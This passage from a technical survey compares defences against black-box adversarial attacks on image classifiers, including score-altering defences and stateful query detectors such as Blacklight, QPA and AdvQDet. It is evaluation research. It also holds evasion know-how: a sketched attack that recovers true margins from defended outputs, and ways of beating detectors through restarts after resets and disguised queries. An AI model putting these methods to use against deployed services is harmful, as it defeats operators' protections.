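| 8.0 | Upper | 9.20 |
| 7.9 | Lower | 7.23 |
| 7.5 | Upper | 8.85 |
| 7.1 | Lower | 7.47 |
| 6.2 | Lower | 7.74 |
| 5.9 | Lower, next interval | 0.03 |

An accept-or-reject attacker that starts at 8.0 accepts the candidate at 7.9. It then rejects those at 7.5, 7.1 and 6.2, which are all better, but would accept the one at 8.6, which is worse. To make further progress, it must get below 6 in a single step.

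Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about this trap for a version that picks the branch at random, using the upper one with probability $p$. Suppose the starting margin is at least $\tau$ and no step changes the true margin by $\epsilon$ or more. An accept-or-reject attacker with unlimited queries then succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$$

This is because the attacker must cross the interval in small steps, and every accepted candidate on the way must land on the upper branch. With $\tau = 6$, $p = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit is 1 in 2,048. If a single step can change the margin by up to 3, the limit rises to 1 in 2, so the theorem guarantees little protection against large steps.

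Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed version, to which the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In the random version, an attacker can repeat a query until two different margins appear, then use the larger one, which comes from the upper branch. (They put the average at five queries when $p = 0.5$, but it is three, the average number of coin tosses needed to see both sides.)

They tested only Square Attack, with a limit of 2,500 queries, and no graded attack. Besides the ordinary and reversing versions, they tried one that accepts half of all worse candidates and one that uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates less often over time. The table shows the accuracy that a WideResNet-50 classifier kept on ImageNet:

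| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Accepts half of worse candidates | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 60.9%. However, simulated annealing is a weak attack here, since it leaves even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy. Its starting temperature is so high that the attacker accepts almost any candidate at first. The 60.9% therefore doesn't measure how well the defence would hold up against a strong attacker who knows about it.

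The formulas suggest a much stronger attack, in which an attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ identifies the branch and recovers the true margin. In each interval, the upper branch gives an apparent margin above $b + h\tau$, and the lower branch gives one below it. An apparent margin of 9.20 lies in the interval from 6 to 12 and above 7.8, so the true margin is $6 + (9.20-7.8)/0.7$, or 8.0. A reading of 7.23 is below 7.8, so the true margin is $6 + (7.8-7.23)/0.3$, or 7.9. If the scores are precise enough, either decision rule would then work as if the model were undefended. Fu and colleagues don't test this attack.

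Normal users always get the original label, but the confidence can be badly wrong. In a two-class model, the defence changes a true margin of 5.9 logits to 0.03, which lowers the reported confidence from 99.7% to about 51%.

### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra and colleagues' anti-adversary layer changes the model's input instead of its output. For each query, it computes the model's gradient, moves the image in the direction that raises confidence in the predicted class, and classifies the result. The label usually stays the same, but each query takes extra computation.

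If the logits are linear, this movement adds the same amount to the margin at every nearby image, so the differences in margin between those images stay the same. The protection comes from converting logits to probabilities. Suppose a two-class model has a margin of 2 logits and the layer adds 6. A candidate that lowers the margin by 0.1 reduces the true class's probability by 0.011 without the layer and by 0.000035 with it.

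With exact scores, an accept-or-reject attacker makes the same choices. A graded attacker whose steps are proportional to the slope would take steps about 300 times smaller, but one who uses signed steps would not. Rounding the probabilities to three decimals would hide the change from both. Averaging doesn't help, because the layer isn't random, but an attacker who sees precise probabilities can convert them back into logit differences. Real models aren't linear, so the layer may also change the logit differences. Alfarra and colleagues' theorem for SimBA doesn't establish how much this slows an attack.

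### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion, from October 2026, uses the model's gradient to choose which scores to return. For each query, it searches for a probability vector that makes the gradient of the apparent loss point as nearly opposite to that of the true loss as possible. It keeps the predicted label and is designed to limit the total absolute change in the probabilities to 0.5. Solving this exactly is difficult, so the defence uses an approximation. On ImageNet, it adjusts the probabilities of only 20 of the 1,000 classes before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

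For graded attacks, Javeri and colleagues give an upper limit on the remaining gradient, which rises if the apparent and true gradients point in opposing directions. For accept-or-reject attacks, they show that if the angle between the two gradients is $\theta$ degrees, the share of wrong comparisons is at least $\theta/180$ minus a correction for curvature that vanishes for very small steps.

The measured average angle was between about 25 and 84 degrees on ten ImageNet images, often near 50, and about 25 to 28 degrees on CIFAR-10. At 50 degrees, the theorem implies that about 28% of very small comparisons are wrong. But at any angle below 90 degrees, the apparent gradient still points partly in the right direction, so the defence does not reverse the gradient as intended.

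These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries:

| Attack | Decision rule | No defence | Input noise, 0.01 | Random Logit Scaling | AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Graded | 98.0% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack | Accept-or-reject | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | Accept-or-reject | 99.0% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |

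The measured angles don't seem large enough to explain these results. With a linear loss, an angle of 27 degrees would reduce either attacker's progress by only 11%. One likely reason is that the defence recalculates its changes for every image. Two candidates that are far apart can then score differently for reasons unrelated to the true loss, which would particularly affect Square Attack and SignHunter because they take large steps.

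Gradient Confusion did less well on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where it held Square Attack to 33.8%, compared with 26.7% for AAA-sine. It doesn't reduce accuracy, but it increases inference time by about 15% and distorts the probabilities more than the other defences do. On ImageNet, the total absolute change in the probabilities averaged 0.58, above the intended limit of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.11 for input noise.

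Javeri and colleagues also tested averaging and the Pendulum attack on ViT-B/16, and report the better result as the worst case:

| Defence | Averaging 10 readings | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Averaging can't help against Gradient Confusion, because the defence returns the same scores every time it receives the same input. The attacker uses ten queries to get one answer. Ordinary Square Attack reached 33.8%, higher than both informed attacks, so the worst case for Gradient Confusion is at least 33.8%. None of the tests uses an attack designed specifically for this defence.

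## How does monitoring of queries affect each rule?

Noise and altered scores affect the reply to each query separately. A service can also compare each query with earlier ones, which researchers call stateful detection, because an attacker usually submits hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images and ordinary users rarely do. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the parts of such a defence: the classifier, a method of reducing each image to a few features, a store of past queries and a similarity threshold. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the service can refuse to answer or ban the account.

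### What the defender has to store

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that keeps a separate query history for each account. A neural network reduces each image to 256 numbers that change little after a slight rotation, shift or brightening. Storing these numbers instead of the images saves space and reduces the risk to users' privacy. For each new query, the detector computes the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries. If the average is below the threshold, the detector reports an attack and clears the history.

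In tests on CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack and a label-only version of NES both eventually succeeded on every image. NES triggered 6,377 detections in an average of 325,200 queries, and Boundary Attack triggered 288 in 14,720. Both were therefore detected once every 51 queries, about as often as possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries. NES would get more of the attacker's accounts banned only because it needs more queries.

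An attacker with many accounts can continue after each ban, so *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all users. It rounds the pixel values coarsely and slides a short window along the image. It turns the contents of each window into a hash, a number that changes completely if any rounded value in the window changes. It keeps 50 hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags a query if more than 25 of them appear in an earlier fingerprint. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about 2 GB, and the defender deletes them periodically, for example once a day.

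Blacklight refuses to answer flagged queries, so its protection depends on its coverage, the share of an attack's queries that it flags:

| Attack | Decision rule | Queries to detection, ImageNet | Coverage, ImageNet | Coverage, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | Graded | 3 | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| NES, label-only | Graded | 6 | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| HopSkipJump | Graded direction | 7 | 98.3% | 96.4% |
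| ECO | Accept-or-reject | 2 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Boundary Attack | Accept-or-reject | 48 | 94.9% | 68.8% |

None of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries when Blacklight refused the queries it flagged. The accept-or-reject attacks have both the highest and the lowest coverage, so the decision rule doesn't explain that ranking.

Refusals could still affect the rules differently. Suppose a detector flags 98% of queries at random. An accept-or-reject attacker with a stored score gets a usable answer for one candidate in 50. A graded attacker using two-sided differences needs both replies for a direction and gets them for only one pair in 2,500. One-sided differences avoid most of this disadvantage because the probes share a reading of the current image. (This calculation isn't from the paper, and real detectors don't flag queries at random.)

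### How false alarms arise

Ordinary users sometimes send similar images too, such as stills from a surveillance camera (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*). Requiring closer similarity before flagging a query reduces these false alarms but lets more attack queries through. When Li, Shan and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15, its false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would refuse 7,400 of them.

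Lee and colleagues reduce false alarms by also checking how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier replies, so the scores of successive queries depend on each other. The researchers expect no such dependence between the scores of successive camera stills. The defender can make this check even if users see only labels. In tests on Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA and Square Attack, the detector identified up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms in at most 6% of cases.

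### What traces do the two rules leave?

Based on the algorithms, an accept-or-reject attacker's queries should form a chain of accepted images, with rejected candidates branching off it. A graded attacker's queries should form a cluster of small probes around one image, then another cluster after a larger move.

Attacks differ widely in how far apart their queries are. On an ImageNet-sized input, a HopSkipJump probe moves the image by 1/150,528 of its current distance from the original, while SurFree's first candidate, at an angle of 30°, moves it by half that distance. Graded attackers need short probes, so their queries are necessarily similar. Accept-or-reject attackers can take longer steps, but SimBA changes a single pixel at each step, which leaves Blacklight's fingerprint of the image almost unchanged.

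The two patterns also become harder to tell apart when most candidates fail, because fifty rejected candidates in a row surround one image in much the same way as fifty probes.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured part of this difference. They take the change from each query to the next and calculate the cosine between successive changes. For three HopSkipJump probes $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, which are nearly perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is

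$$\frac{(u_2-u_1)\cdot(u_3-u_2)}{\|u_2-u_1\|\,\|u_3-u_2\|} \approx -\frac{1}{2}$$

*Mind the Gap* shows in its supplement that NES often gives a cosine of about −0.71 because it queries each direction and its opposite. Unrelated images have an average cosine of about −0.5, but their values vary much more than an attack's. By the same formula, three rejected Square Attack candidates also give −0.5 if their squares are the same size and don't overlap.

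Park and colleagues' detector, GWAD, classifies a histogram of the last 256 cosines. It detected at least 99.4% of the query sequences from each of six attacks, including SimBA, Boundary Attack, NES and HopSkipJump. It was sometimes much worse at identifying which attack it had detected. On CIFAR-10, it detected every SimBA sequence but identified only 5.6% of them as SimBA. The detector's training data included all six attacks, so these results don't show how well it would detect others.

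### Query Provenance Analysis: linking queries into a graph

Blacklight looks for a single close match. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, instead look for large groups of related queries. Their detector, QPA, works as follows:

1. Link each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless even that similarity is below a threshold.
2. Add up the similarities along all the links in each connected group.
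3. Use a statistical test to find groups with unusually high totals.
4. Pass groups of more than 15 queries to a neural network, which judges from their structure whether they come from an attack.

Suppose an attacker submits 16 queries, each after the first having a similarity of 0.3 to its closest predecessor, while an ordinary user submits two photographs with a similarity of 0.9. A detector that flags any similarity above 0.5 would flag the user and miss the attacker. QPA adds up the similarities in each group, which gives 4.5 for the attacker and 0.9 for the user.

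Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed attack queries with 99 times as many ordinary ones. The table compares QPA's results with their rerun of Blacklight:

| Attack | Type | QPA coverage, ImageNet | QPA queries to detection, ImageNet | Blacklight coverage, ImageNet | QPA coverage, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Accept-or-reject | 99% | 18.6 | 3% | 94% |
| Square Attack | Accept-or-reject | 99% | 17.8 | 98% | 100% |
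| SurFree | Accept-or-reject | 99% | 18.4 | 5% | 81% |
| NES | Gradient-estimating | 99% | 17.7 | 98% | 99% |
| HopSkipJump | Gradient-estimating | 98% | 17.7 | 95% | 89% |
| QEBA | Gradient-estimating | 97% | 18.8 | 94% | 76% |

QPA detects both types about equally well. Across the paper's four datasets, its average coverage is 97% for the accept-or-reject attacks and 95% for the gradient-estimating ones, and it detects them after about 21 and 19 queries, respectively. Detection takes at least 16 queries because QPA doesn't classify smaller groups. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the accept-or-reject attacks were untargeted and the others were targeted.

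Blacklight's results in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues fit the reasoning about distances between queries. It flagged nearly all the queries from the gradient-estimating attacks, which use short probes, but few from SurFree and Boundary Attack. However, Blacklight's developers reported 94.9% coverage for Boundary Attack on ImageNet, compared with 3% in these tests. The developers ran a targeted version of the attack, while Li, Zhang and colleagues ran an untargeted one, so the attacker's setup may matter more than the decision rule.

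QPA also had fewer false alarms on similar ordinary images. On frames from videos of faces, it flagged 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight.

### The 2026 evaluation of stateful detectors

Ali, Azad and colleagues tested QPA, GWAD and a third detector, AdvQDet, and found weaknesses in all three (*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Birmingham City University, 2026). AdvQDet compares images using a large pretrained encoder that its developers trained further to recognise attacked copies.

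GWAD failed against the ordinary Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of images, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of its queries. GWAD had not been trained on Square Attack. The squares also initially covered 80% of the image, so successive squares overlapped heavily. This probably spread out the cosines and made them resemble those of unrelated images.

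QPA's protection depended on the perturbation budget. Square Attack succeeded on 1% of ImageNet images with L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, but on 32.5% with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, even though QPA flagged 98.1% of its queries. Ali and colleagues emphasise the change of norm, but the L2 budgets also seem much stricter, since most studies use 5. The attack may have succeeded despite the flagging because it is fast. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' test on ResNet-50 with the same L-infinity budget, it needed a median of 11 queries, fewer than QPA needs to classify a group.

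Detectors also have to clear their stored queries, which lets an attacker start again with new random choices. Four restarts raised Square Attack's success rate against QPA from 32.5% to 41.5%. Li, Zhang and colleagues had estimated that an attacker who stops at each detection and waits for QPA's daily reset would need 333 days, averaged over all their attacks and datasets. By the same calculation, their untargeted Square Attack on ImageNet, which averages 346 queries, would take about 19 days.

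AdvQDet limited the ordinary Square Attack to a 4.5% success rate, and all those successes came on the first query, when there were no earlier queries to compare it with. But AdvQDet raised many false alarms on traffic signs. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, it wrongly matched 91% of "speed limit 30" signs with a different kind of sign, and at 0.95 it wrongly matched 32%. Because AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored label of the most similar image, an ordinary user could get the wrong speed limit.

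### Adaptive attackers and randomised inputs

Attackers who know about a detector can change their queries to look less alike. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, which succeeded on average 78% of the time against Blacklight but only 4% against QPA. Ali and colleagues then designed another that, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and four restarts, succeeded on 54.5% of images against QPA, which flagged only 3.5% of its queries. A claim that a detector stops nearly all attacks therefore applies only to the attacks, budgets and reset schedule tested. Ali and colleagues recommend varying all of these and reporting false alarms as well. Even a detector that passes such tests can't detect an attack while the attacker prepares it entirely on a surrogate model.

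Randomising the input made AdvQDet more robust. Ali and colleagues added random cropping and resizing before classification and repeated their adaptive attack:

| L-infinity budget | Restarts | Attack success, AdvQDet alone | Attack success, with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.05 | 9 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.07 | 15 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.09 | 21 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

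Some of this benefit is specific to this attack, because cropping removed part of what the attacker used to disguise the queries. A stronger version of the attack with more queries raised the 11% in the first row to 17%.

Monitoring and randomised inputs may also reinforce each other as defences. Averaging repeated readings greatly helped Square Attack against input noise, but it requires submitting the same image many times, which is the easiest pattern for a stateful detector to recognise. An attacker can avoid this repetition by using larger probes instead of averaging.
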